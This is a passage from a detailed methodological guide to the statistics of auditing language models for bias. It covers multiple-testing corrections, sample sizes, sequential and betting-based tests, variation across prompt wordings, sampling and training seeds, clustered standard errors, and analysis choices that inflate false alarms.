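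Cherian and Candès prove that this works in large samples if the groups do not overlap. It also works for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes-or-no, because such outcomes create the kind of positive dependence that Benjamini-Hochberg tolerates. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the average rate. In practice the auditor must estimate it from the same data, but in trials on census data the share of false flags stayed well below 10% even with an estimated rate. The result covers one-sided tests of group averages, so it does not automatically apply to the loan auditor's two-sided tests of 200 attributes.

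The COMPAS audit flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants, too, it flagged mainly the younger ones. A separate search for groups whose high-risk ratings were less often correct flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These groups are nested, and the flag on women is based on the average over all women, so the youngest could account for most of the shortfall in correct ratings.

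An auditor may also want to certify that groups are within tolerance. Cherian and Candès regard a false certificate as more harmful than a false flag, so for certificates they limit the family-wise error rate. They resample the largest deviation across all groups, much as maxT does, which loses less power than Bonferroni when groups overlap. The limit is reliable only with a fairly large sample. In one simulation with a 10% limit, at least one false certificate appeared in 17% of trials with 400 data points and in 9.5% with 1,600. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers another way to flag groups, using p-values from empirical likelihood, which does not require the auditor to assume a distribution for the data.

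### The price in test items

A stricter cut-off requires more pairs. For 200 tests, the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00025 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 3.66. With 20% of pairs discordant, detecting a 3-point bias with 80% power then takes

n ≈ (3.66 + 0.84)² × 0.20/0.03² ≈ 4,500

pairs per attribute, compared with 1,740 for a single test. Over 200 attributes that is 1.8 million model decisions instead of about 700,000. The requirement grows slowly as the list gets longer: each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds about 1,200 pairs per attribute. If the auditor keeps to 1,740 pairs, the power falls to about 20%, and the corrected audit finds two of the ten real biases.

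Benjamini-Hochberg needs fewer pairs when there are several biases to find. If eight attributes are flagged, the cut-off at rank 8 is 0.002, eight times the Bonferroni cut-off, and about 3,400 pairs are enough.

Very small cut-offs also require more data or more computation. At a cut-off of 0.00025, the exact McNemar test needs at least 13 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, instead of six. Chandrahas warns that a shuffling test with N shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/(N + 1). At the same cut-off, it therefore needs at least 3,999 shuffles before any result can pass.

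### Which tests belong to one family

All these corrections depend on the number of tests in the *family*, the set of tests that share one error guarantee. An audit can vary attributes, models, tasks and metrics, and no statistical rule determines which of these to count together. A sensible approach is to start from the claim the auditor will make and count every test that could have led to it. If the auditor tests 200 attributes and will report any that turn out significant, the family contains 200 tests. If a regulator asked in advance whether religion affects loan decisions, the test of religion can be its own family, even if the auditor later tests other attributes.

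For the same reason, Chandrahas was right to correct for all 36 pairs of language models, not just the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The data determined which models were neighbours, and any two could have ended up next to each other.

It is less clear whether to correct for multiple tests across models. Arcuschin and colleagues correct within each run, which covers one model on one task. Seven models and three tasks make 21 runs, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 66%. A bank considering a single model has good reason to prefer the correction within a run, since its risk of being misled about that model does not depend on how many others the auditors tested. A claim about which model is most biased draws on all 21 runs, so it needs a correction across all of them.

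When a system writes text instead of making yes-or-no decisions, auditors can measure its output in many ways, and each metric adds more tests. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, varied the gender and social status that Chilean names suggest and compared the advice that three language models gave in nine domains. With about ten measures of style and quality, this makes roughly 540 comparisons, of which about 27 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The clearest differences were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names and Qwen-2.5 to users with low-status names. Both p-values were below 0.001. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 such results in 540 comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain both. The researchers corrected for multiple testing within each comparison of word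 use, but not across domains, models and metrics. They describe the pattern across domains as descriptive evidence only and recommend choosing metrics in advance.

An auditor may leave a test out of the count of tests only if the reason for dropping it has nothing to do with its result. Arcuschin and colleagues removed some attributes before testing because the models already mentioned them openly, and left these out of the count. They still counted any attribute they dropped midway because its results looked weak.

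The family of tests also has to be fixed in advance because both kinds of correction can be manipulated. A developer could hide a bias from a Bonferroni-corrected audit by insisting on hundreds of irrelevant attributes. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, an auditor could make it easier for other attributes to count as findings by adding ones that obviously matter, such as income. If twenty of these joined the ten tests above, the fifth p-value, 0.041, would move to rank 25 of 30, where the cut-off is 0.0417, and would become a finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also applies only to the full list of findings, so an auditor who publishes only the race-related ones cannot claim that at most 5% of those are false on average.

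A Bonferroni correction can divide the 5% unequally among the tests. The auditor could reserve half of it for gender, race and religion and spread the other half over the remaining 197 attributes. The three priority attributes would then need about 2,700 pairs each instead of 4,500, and the others about 4,900. The two halves of an equivalence test need no correction because, as Hemerik explains, at most one of their null hypotheses can be true. Hemerik also describes methods that give a lower bound on the number of real effects in every possible subset of the tests, with all the bounds holding at once. An auditor could then choose a subset after seeing the data, such as the gender attributes, and still have a valid lower bound on how many of them have a real effect.

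### Why significant biases look too large

Selecting results by significance also distorts the estimates of real biases. Suppose a formal tone raises approvals by 1 percentage point and the standard error is 1 point, as with 1,000 pairs of which 10% are discordant. The power is about 17%. An estimate must be at least 1.96 points in size to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.96 times the true bias. Significant estimates average about 2.5 points in size, and about 1% of them have the wrong sign. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin drew attention to these errors in 2014, calling them type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors.

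Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse if the sample size stays the same, because an estimate has to be larger to reach significance. The table assumes a standard error of 1 point throughout.

| True bias (points) | Power, one test | Average significant estimate | Power, Bonferroni for 200 tests | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.4% | 4.0 |
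| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 5% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 25% | 4.3 |
| 5 | over 99% | 5.0 | 91% | 5.2 |

After the correction, significant estimates average about 4 points whether the true bias is 1 point or 3, so auditors can learn little from them about the size of a small bias.

The strict procedure used by Arcuschin and colleagues suppresses borderline detections, so it is reasonable to treat the number of biases they found as a lower bound. They suggest reading their effects of 3 to 5 points as lower bounds too, but selecting only significant results tends to exaggerate effect sizes. According to their power calculations, the smallest bias detectable with 1,600 pairs, 20% of them discordant, is 4.6 points at a significance level of 0.001, which is typical of their corrected tests. The average bias they report is 3.4 points. With 10% discordant pairs, the minimum would be about 3.3 points, so the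 amount of exaggeration depends on the model and attribute. The strongest results should be affected very little. For example, the 6-point ethnicity effect in Claude Sonnet 4 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, far below any cut-off used in the audit.

An auditor who needs a trustworthy size can estimate the bias again on fresh data or shrink the estimates towards their common mean.

### Checking before the audit is complete

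Testing repeatedly as data come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests formal tone after every 350 pairs and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. With five checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, which is lower than the 23% for five separate attributes because each check reuses the earlier data. With ten checks, it is 19%. An auditor who never stops checking will eventually get a significant result even for an attribute that has no effect.

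Medical researchers faced this problem in clinical trials, where they want to stop early if a treatment clearly works. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a method that requires very strong evidence to stop early and leaves the threshold for the final test almost unchanged. The table applies their boundaries to five checks on one loan attribute, with 20% of pairs discordant.

| Check | Pairs so far | Cut-off for the p-value | Smallest significant estimate (points) |
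|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.000005 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 720 | 0.0013 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 0.0084 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1,440 | 0.023 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 0.041 | 2.2 |

The overall chance of a false alarm is 5%. The design needs at most about 60 more pairs than a single test with the same power, and it often finishes sooner if the bias is real. The last column shows that stopping early exaggerates the bias further. An audit that stops at the second check will report a bias of at least 5.4 points even if the true bias is 3.

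These boundaries assume a fixed schedule. *Alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, lets the auditor add or move checks, provided that the results so far do not influence the timing. The auditor chooses a function for the total false-alarm probability used by each point in the audit. A common choice that resembles the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries is

α(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t))

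where t is the share of the planned pairs collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It allows 0.6% by the halfway point, 2.4% by three quarters and 5% by the end. At each check, the auditor sets the cut-off so that the total stays within this allowance.

Arcuschin and colleagues use this formula with the Bonferroni-corrected level in place of 5%. They start with 200 applications, double the sample at each stage, and finish in four to six stages. But as they describe the procedure, they compare the p-value at each stage directly with α(t), which is meant to be a running total across stages. The last stage alone then uses the full false-alarm allowance, and false alarms from earlier stages add to it. For one attribute at the 5% level with five evenly spaced checks, this would raise the false-alarm rate to about 6%. The excess should be small at their much stricter levels,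 because the early cut-offs are very hard to reach.

They also stop testing an attribute when a significant result looks very unlikely. Once an attribute has at least 25 discordant pairs, they simulate the rest of the audit, assuming the bias equals its current estimate, and drop the attribute if fewer than 1% of simulations end with a significant result. This *futility stopping* cannot create false alarms, since it only removes potential findings, but it can miss real biases. Together, the two stopping rules cut the cost of testing every attribute on every application by about a third.

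### Tests that allow a check at any time

An auditor who monitors a deployed system may have no planned end date, so the share t has no meaning. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) adapt a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. The test treats the audit as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the system is fair. They designed it for decisions about two groups of people, but it also works for counterfactual pairs.

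The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each pair, chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. If the model approves only the formal version, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ. If it approves only the casual version, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ, and if the decisions agree, the wealth does not change. When tone has no effect, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes the auditor chooses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a bias if the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

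The stakes determine how quickly the test detects a real bias. In the audit with 65 flips towards formal tone and 35 towards casual, a constant stake of 0.3 would turn 1 into about 97, well past the threshold, while a stake of 0.1 would turn it into only about 12. The auditor does not know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts it after each result. With 20% of pairs discordant and a 3-point bias, an auditor who knew the direction and size of the bias would need about 1,330 pairs on average, and one who had to learn the stake would need more.

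Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. In the credit data, the gap between the groups was about 3 points. Repeated ordinary tests without a correction sometimes finished sooner, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. The betting test kept false alarms within its set limit and was usually faster than repeated tests that halved the significance level with each new batch of data. Those repeated tests are a weak comparison, because their cut-off falls to 0.0016 by the fifth batch. The paper does not compare betting with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries or other sequential methods. For a one-off audit of fixed size, these results give no reason to prefer betting. Its advantage is in continuous monitoring, where it also allows for changes to the model or to the population of applicants.

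The auditor can bet while searching many attributes by keeping a separate wealth for each one. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg called *e-BH* then selects the findings. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that e-BH limits the false discovery rate under any dependence between the attributes. To report k findings among 200 attributes at the 5% level, the auditor needs k attributes that each have a wealth of at least 200/(0.05 × k). A single finding therefore requires a wealth of 4,000, and ten findings require 400 each.

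## What repeated runs show about sampling, prompt wording and training seeds

Corrections for multiple tests and repeated checks work only if the standard error behind each test is right. For the standard error to include the effects of prompt wording and training runs, the auditor has to vary both. The variance of the estimated bias is then the sum of four terms:

variance = σ_train²/R + σ_word²/W + ω²/n + σ_ans²/(n × K)

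R is the number of training runs, W the number of prompt wordings, n the number of applications and K the number of answers to each version. σ_train and σ_word are the standard deviations of the bias between training runs and between wordings. As in Miller's sample-size formula, ω² is the variance of the bias between applications, and σ_ans² is the sampling noise in a pair of answers. The formula assumes each application appears in only one wording.

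Extra answers reduce only the last term, and extra applications reduce the last two. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, an audit with one wording has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many applications it includes. It cannot reliably detect an average bias below 5.6 points. Using ten wordings reduces this part of the standard error to 2/√10, or 0.63 points.

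Which terms belong in the sum depends on the claim. If a lender always uses the same prompt with the same model, an auditor who tests exactly that combination can leave out the wording and training terms. An auditor who concludes that the model favours formal writing in general has to include the wording term, because that claim also covers prompts that other lenders might write. A claim about a training method requires the training term as well.

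### Comparing a prompt with itself

An auditor can measure how many discordant pairs arise without any bias by sending the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, did this with a clinical agent, a language model that works through a case in several steps, from triage to prescription. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The share was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the share of differing decisions ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor vendor explained the ranking.

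Bellibatlu and colleagues call this share the *instability floor*. If an audit swapped the patient's race and 8.7% of decisions changed, the agent's own inconsistency could account for all of the changes.

It is tempting to conclude that a model is unbiased whenever its share of discordant pairs is no higher than the floor, but this is wrong. Take again the applicant with approval probabilities of 0.70 for the formal version and 0.64 for the casual one. Two answers to the formal version differ with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 42.0%, and two answers to the casual version differ with probability 46.1%. The average floor is 44.0%. One answer to each version gives a discordant pair with probability 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.30, or 44.4%. The 6-point bias has added only its square, 0.36 percentage points. In general,

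discordant share = average floor of the two versions + (bias)²

for each application. An auditor who had measured the floor on the casual version alone would even have found fewer discordant pairs than the floor of 46.1%.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the same example, 25.2% of pairs favour the formal version and 19.2% favour the casual one, a difference of the full 6 points. McNemar's test uses this difference and remains valid with one answer per version, but it can miss a bias that helps some applicants and hurts others equally. To find such a bias, the auditor needs repeated answers to both versions of each application.

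The floor also helps with planning, because its average over both versions equals σ_ans². Suppose 20% of formal-casual pairs are discordant and 15% of same-prompt pairs are. For a small average bias, sampling noise accounts for 0.15 of the variance of 0.20, and real differences between applications account for the other 0.05. Collecting five answers per version would reduce the total variance to 0.05 + 0.15/5, or 0.08. Detecting a 3-point bias would then take about 700 applications instead of 1,740, but about 7,000 model decisions instead of 3,480.

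Rerunning the same prompt does not show how a model reacts to a harmless edit, so *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a paraphrase as the baseline. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. In later tests, a language model paraphrased each prompt, changing about as much text as the attribute swap did, because longer edits could be expected to change more answers.

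This result undermines raw flip rates as evidence of gender bias, but it does not show that gender has no effect on the model's answers. For a yes-or-no decision, a 9-point shift in the same direction in every case would add only 0.8 points to the flip rate. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answer probabilities, which also register shifts too small to change the answer, and using regression to find the direction. When they applied the paraphrase baseline to an earlier study of treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, where about six would be expected by chance at an uncorrected 5% level. The same framework did find a clear directional gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

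*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) combines several of these safeguards by comparing each estimate with the models' variation between runs, calculating intervals by resampling whole cases, and setting equivalence margins.

### Why not switch the sampling off

Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls how random their answers are. At temperature 0, a model should always choose its most probable answer, which would remove the sampling noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this setting with four models on their own computers. Three gave identical decisions in five runs, and the fourth became much more consistent. A model they accessed through a provider's service still gave different decisions across runs.

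Even when lowering the temperature works, Miller advises against it unless the low setting is the one under study, because it changes what the audit measures. At temperature 0, the applicant with approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.64 would be approved both times, and the 6-point bias would vanish. With probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, the model would always approve the formal version and always reject the casual one, so a 6-point bias would become 100 points. The average bias over all applicants could rise or fall. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature 0 raises the average from 67% to 75% and makes the variance between questions five times as large.

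If the model can give its decision in the first word, the auditor can read the probability of that word, which removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behaviour. Otherwise it is safer to sample several answers per question, though each extra answer reduces the variance by less. For yes-or-no scores on questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

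A majority vote over repeated answers differs from an average. In the clinical study, voting over five runs removed 39% of the floor (95% interval, 18% to 64%). But voting is a new decision rule, so an audit that uses it applies only to a lender that also takes a majority vote.

### How often to repeat a single prompt

Some audits ask a model one question many times instead of using many test items. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied this design for brand recommendations, where the auditor repeatedly asks a chatbot the same shopping question and counts the brands it names. In simulated audits comparing two versions of one question on one model, five runs per version, the number several published studies had used, gave a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 to detect a large difference. Power reached 0.8 at 15 to 25 runs.

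A "large" difference here means a *Cliff's δ* of 0.474, where δ is the probability that a random answer to one version names more brands than a random answer to the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. For a medium difference of 0.33, the audit needs at least 30 runs. With three runs per version, the rank test in these simulations cannot reach the 5% level, because the p-value is 0.1 even when every answer to one version names more brands than every answer to the other.

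Żatuchin also offers a rule for choosing the number of runs from a pilot of about ten. The pilot provides two variances, one between the prompts' true averages and one between answers to the same prompt. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in the measured averages that comes from real differences between prompts:

reliability = between / (between + within/runs)

Setting this to 0.80 and solving gives runs = 4 × within/between. For 250 different questions about product categories, the variance was 0.414 between questions and 0.080 within them, so one run per question was enough. For five versions of one gift question put to Gemini, the variance between versions was so small that the formula gave 56 runs, and the 95% interval had no finite upper limit.

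A bias audit compares two nearly identical versions of a question, so it resembles the gift question more than the 250 categories. An audit with high reliability can distinguish a question about cars from one about shampoo, but it may still miss a small shift between a husband's gift and a wife's. Żatuchin therefore recommends planning for statistical power separately.

The reliability formula worked well on outside data. Żatuchin preregistered the analysis and applied it to three public collections of repeated answers, two on political questionnaires and one on benchmark tasks. Estimates from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of averages over various numbers of runs to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cells, and the other two counted as partial successes. Other preregistered predictions failed, including the claim that reliability at five runs would always be below 0.80. In the one collection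 large enough to test power, the median power for large differences was 0.43 at five runs and reached 0.80 at ten. Some of these differences were well above 0.474, which may explain why power was higher than in the simulation.

The paper's other results warrant caution. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, a company that sells a product using the method, and all five brand studies the paper re-analyses are his own. According to a correction in the second version, the first version contained results from synthetic data because the analysis notebook had replaced the real study files with the output of a data generator. Another analysis had counted the word "Research" instead of brands.

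The correction withdraws the fixed recommendations based on the synthetic results, such as 10 to 12 runs for a confirmatory study. It also withdraws gender comparisons for three models. In the one remaining comparison, Gemini named 11.3 brands in gift ideas for men and 12.9 for women, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The power figures come from a new simulation, which other researchers can check without the brand data. The results on outside data did not change.

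### Answers that do not count as independent

Repeated answers become misleading when the auditor counts each one as a new test item. Suppose an audit inserts 40 names into each of 50 sentence templates and collects 2,000 answers. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9

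The 2,000 answers then carry about as much information as 2,000/4.9, or 408, independent ones. Adding more names would hardly help, because 50 templates with this correlation can never carry more information than 500 independent answers. Using 100 templates with 20 names each would still produce 2,000 answers, but they would be equivalent to about 690 independent ones.

The remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which adds the correlations within each group to the usual formula. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. If there were no real difference, a standard error three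 times too small would produce a false positive about half the time in an ordinary 5% test.

These ratios apply to benchmark scores. The problem may be smaller in a paired bias audit, because pairing cancels whatever affects both versions equally. The auditor should therefore calculate the correlation from the differences between versions.

Treating repeats as independent is called *pseudoreplication*, and it matters most in very large audits. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into about 12,300 sentence templates. With 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats, this produced about 1.9 billion data points. At that scale, almost any difference would be statistically significant in a test on individual answers. The researchers averaged all the results for each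 name and tested the averages, so a comparison of left-wing and right-wing politicians had at most 984 observations, one per politician.

That unit suits claims about politicians, but not every claim in the study. Elbouanani and colleagues also conclude that training models to follow instructions reduces bias, again using the names as observations. They compare only 12 models with this training to four without it, and several of the models come from the same families. More names make the estimates for these 16 models more precise, but provide little evidence about whether other models would show the same difference.

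Significance tests should also account for dependence among answers to different wordings of the same prompt. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combined three headers, three instructions, three footers and two layouts into 54 versions of each prompt, and collected 25 answers to each version. Its significance tests treat the resulting 1,350 answers per prompt as dependent.

### How far the wording moves a measured bias

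*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) reported that changing the prompt could change which models ranked as most biased. More recent studies show that prompt changes have large effects on individual answers and smaller effects on average scores, and rarely reverse the direction of the measured bias.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) put statements to eight models in five equivalent wordings. The model's choice changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. More calls give a model more chances to change its answer, so the study also compared equal numbers of different wordings and identical repeats. Across three wordings, 10.5% of choices changed, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording was ordinary inconsistency.

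Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. If the scores follow a normal distribution, ranges of that size correspond to standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points, although some of this variation is sampling noise. The ranking of the models changed little under four of the wordings and more under the fifth, mostly among the middle-ranked models.

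The bias measured in a counterfactual audit may vary less, because a wording that raises approvals equally for both versions doesn't change the difference between them. Arcuschin and colleagues checked how much their estimates depended on the text used to express each attribute. For nine attributes in the hiring task, they had a language model write three sets of variants and tested each set on Gemma 3 12B at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the estimated bias across sets averaged 0.64 points, and no attribute's effect changed direction. But the estimate for Spanish language ability was 2.6 points with one set and 0.7 with another, an almost fourfold difference. The check varied only the wording of the attributes, and changing the instructions to the model could add more variation.

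Elbouanani and colleagues varied the prompt format. Adding worked examples raised the average size of the bias from 0.074 to 0.092 on their standardised scale. The average was 0.088 with numerical labels and 0.076 with labels in words. The direction of the biases did not change.

Changing the answer scale can affect results more than rewording the prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Places with high infant mortality got lower intelligence ratings under the original prompt and three rewordings, but not when the scale was changed so that 0 stood for the highest level. Its answers to factual questions about temperature and infant mortality still tracked the true values under the changed prompts, which suggests that the model could generally follow them.

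*EconEvals* (2025) used 36 versions of a prompt to measure how patient language models are in financial decisions. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the scores, and the wording explained 0.31%. The wording's share can be small because the models differ greatly, so it does not by itself show that wording has little effect on the scores. The study also differs from a bias audit in that it measured the models' general preferences, not a difference of a few points within one model.

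An auditor who ignores how effects vary with prompt wording can get more false alarms by collecting more data. Suppose formal tone has no effect on average across all reasonable prompts, but its effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If 20% of pairs are discordant, an audit using one wording and 2,000 pairs would find a significant bias about 38% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, that rises to about 67%. Each finding would probably be right about the prompt tested but wrong about the model in general.

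The wordings also have to mean the same thing. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) varied whether the prompt contained fairness instructions or made the purpose of the test apparent. Results from such prompts show how the model behaves when it has cues that someone is testing it for bias, so an auditor should not average them with results from simple rewordings.

### Training runs and models that change in service

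Training starts from random numbers, and the *seed* that generates them can affect the bias of the finished model. In 2021, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. In a case study on gender bias, they showed that analyzing several versions could measure effects that a single version might not reveal.

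In some newer systems, the training seed affects results by more than the uncertainty an ordinary audit reports. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the range of results was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings.

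Variation between seeds can also be mistaken for the effect of something else, such as missing data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined audits that recommend one of several candidate models. Missing demographic data changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases, but repeating the same audit with complete data and another seed changed it in 53.8%.

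Other measures are more stable. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two data sets, and its measure of bias in the model's internal representations varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.003. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in cognitive biases over three fine-tuning seeds, but the averages over seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original models.

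Three runs are too few to measure this variation well. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate. Most of these studies also repeated only the last stage of training, so they don't show how much bias would vary if a developer retrained a large model from the beginning. An outside auditor usually cannot repeat even the last stage, so the audit's conclusion should name the exact model version and not extend to the next one.

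A provider can also change a model that is already in service. Żatuchin points out that changes to the hardware, safety filters or routing of requests can alter the answers even if the version name stays the same. He checked for such *drift* and found none, but the check covered only 36 minutes, so it is weak evidence about an audit that takes weeks. An older collection contains ChatGPT's answers to political questions over 100 rounds. A comparison of the first and second halves flagged 16% of the combinations of question and assigned persona, but none of 180 combinations with politically neutral questions, so real change is a plausible explanation.

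One of Żatuchin's drift checks, a regression, also proved faulty on the neutral questions. It flagged 142 of the 180 neutral combinations because its standard error became unreliable when answers hardly varied. He now recommends a permutation test instead.

A lender's auditor can guard against drift, or slow change in the model, by sending the two versions of each application one after the other, in random order, so that drift affects both versions about equally. If the auditor sent all the formal applications in the first week and all the casual ones in the second, drift could look exactly like a bias.

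### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Suppose the lender's auditor can make 4,000 model calls, enough for 2,000 pairs of decisions. The bias varies by 2 points between wordings, 20% of pairs are discordant, and sampling noise and real differences between applications contribute equally to the variance. The table compares five ways to use the calls, assuming that changing the wording shifts the bias equally for all applications.

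| Design | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 2,000 applications | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 wording, 400 applications, 5 answers per version | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 wordings, the same 200 applications in each | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 wordings, 200 different applications in each | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 40 wordings, 50 different applications in each | 1.0 | 2.9 |

With a fixed number of calls, an auditor does best to collect one answer per version, use a new application for every pair, and use as many equivalent prompt wordings as they can write and check, with different applications in each. Extra wordings require no extra calls because the total number of applications stays the same. Testing the same applications in every wording uses calls that could have gone to new applications, so it is worthwhile mainly when the auditor wants to compare the wordings.

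The standard error has to account for clustering by wording. With only ten wordings, the auditor has to estimate the variation between them from ten averages, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.3 to about 3.7 points. With 40 wordings, the adjustment is negligible. A small pilot cannot show whether that many wordings are necessary, because measuring one wording's bias with a standard error of 2 points would take 500 applications for that wording alone. It is therefore simpler to use many wordings from the start.

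Repeated answers become worthwhile when applications are scarce or expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. If c is the cost of a new application divided by the cost of one more answer to both versions, the most efficient number of answers per version is

K = √(c × σ_ans²/ω²)

The same-prompt comparison gives σ_ans². When the average bias is small, subtracting σ_ans² from the discordant share gives ω². If σ_ans² and ω² are equal and writing an application costs as much as 25 pairs of answers, the auditor should collect five answers to each version. If applications cost nothing to produce, one answer to each version is enough.

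## How an auditor's choices of analysis change the result

The calculations so far assume that the auditor chose the design and the test before seeing any answers. Suppose instead that the lender's auditor collects 1,000 counterfactual pairs for formal tone, half from home loans and half from business loans, and looks at the flips before deciding what to test. The overall split is nearly even, with 54 flips favouring formal tone and 46 favouring casual, but among the business loans it is 32 to 18. The auditor reasons that lenders expect business owners to write formally, tests only the business loans, and gets a p-value of 0.048.

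The auditor ran only one test, but chose it after seeing which loans showed the larger difference. If that had been the home loans, the auditor could have argued just as sensibly that lenders read those applications more closely. If tone has no effect and the auditor always tests whichever looks strongest of the home loans, the business loans and the two combined, the chance of a false alarm is about 11.5% instead of 5%.

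Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that many researchers let the data guide their choice of analysis without intending to cheat. They came to regret the word "fishing", because researchers who ran only one analysis assume the criticism doesn't apply to them. But a p-value describes what would happen in other samples, so it depends on which analysis the researcher would have run on those samples. In one of their examples, a study of arm circumference and political attitudes found no significant overall link, but found that the link differed between richer and poorer men. In the American data, this difference became significant only after the researchers dropped two unreliable survey questions. These decisions depended on the data, though each may have been reasonable.

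A Bonferroni correction for the tests reported does not help here, because the auditor reported only one test and the correction divides 5% by one. Dividing by three would restore the guarantee in this example, but an auditor who never wrote down the alternatives cannot say how many there were. Gelman (2016), commenting on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, wrote that even knowing how many analyses the researchers ran is not enough.

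Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much such choices raise the false-alarm rate. They simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per group. Choosing among two related outcomes and their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%, optional adjustment for gender to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). A larger sample offers little protection, because a test's false-alarm rate does not fall as the sample grows.

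### Counting the choices in one audit

An audit of a language model involves more choices than most psychology experiments. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether ethnicity affects loan decisions, and the model replies to each application with a short letter. The auditor then has to classify the letters, often with a *judge model*, a second language model that labels or scores the first one's answers. The table lists options that a careful auditor could defend.

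| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of ethnicity | first name, full name, stated ethnicity | 3 |
| Template | application form, letter | 2 |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | none, generic loan officer, the lender's own | 3 |
| Temperature | 0, the provider's default | 2 |
| Model version | a dated release, the latest | 2 |
| Refusals to decide | drop the pair, count as rejection, analyse separately | 3 |
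| Reader of the letters | keyword rule, judge model A, judge model B | 3 |
| Metric | approval, amount offered, warmth of the letter | 3 |
| Exclusions | none, implausible applications | 2 |

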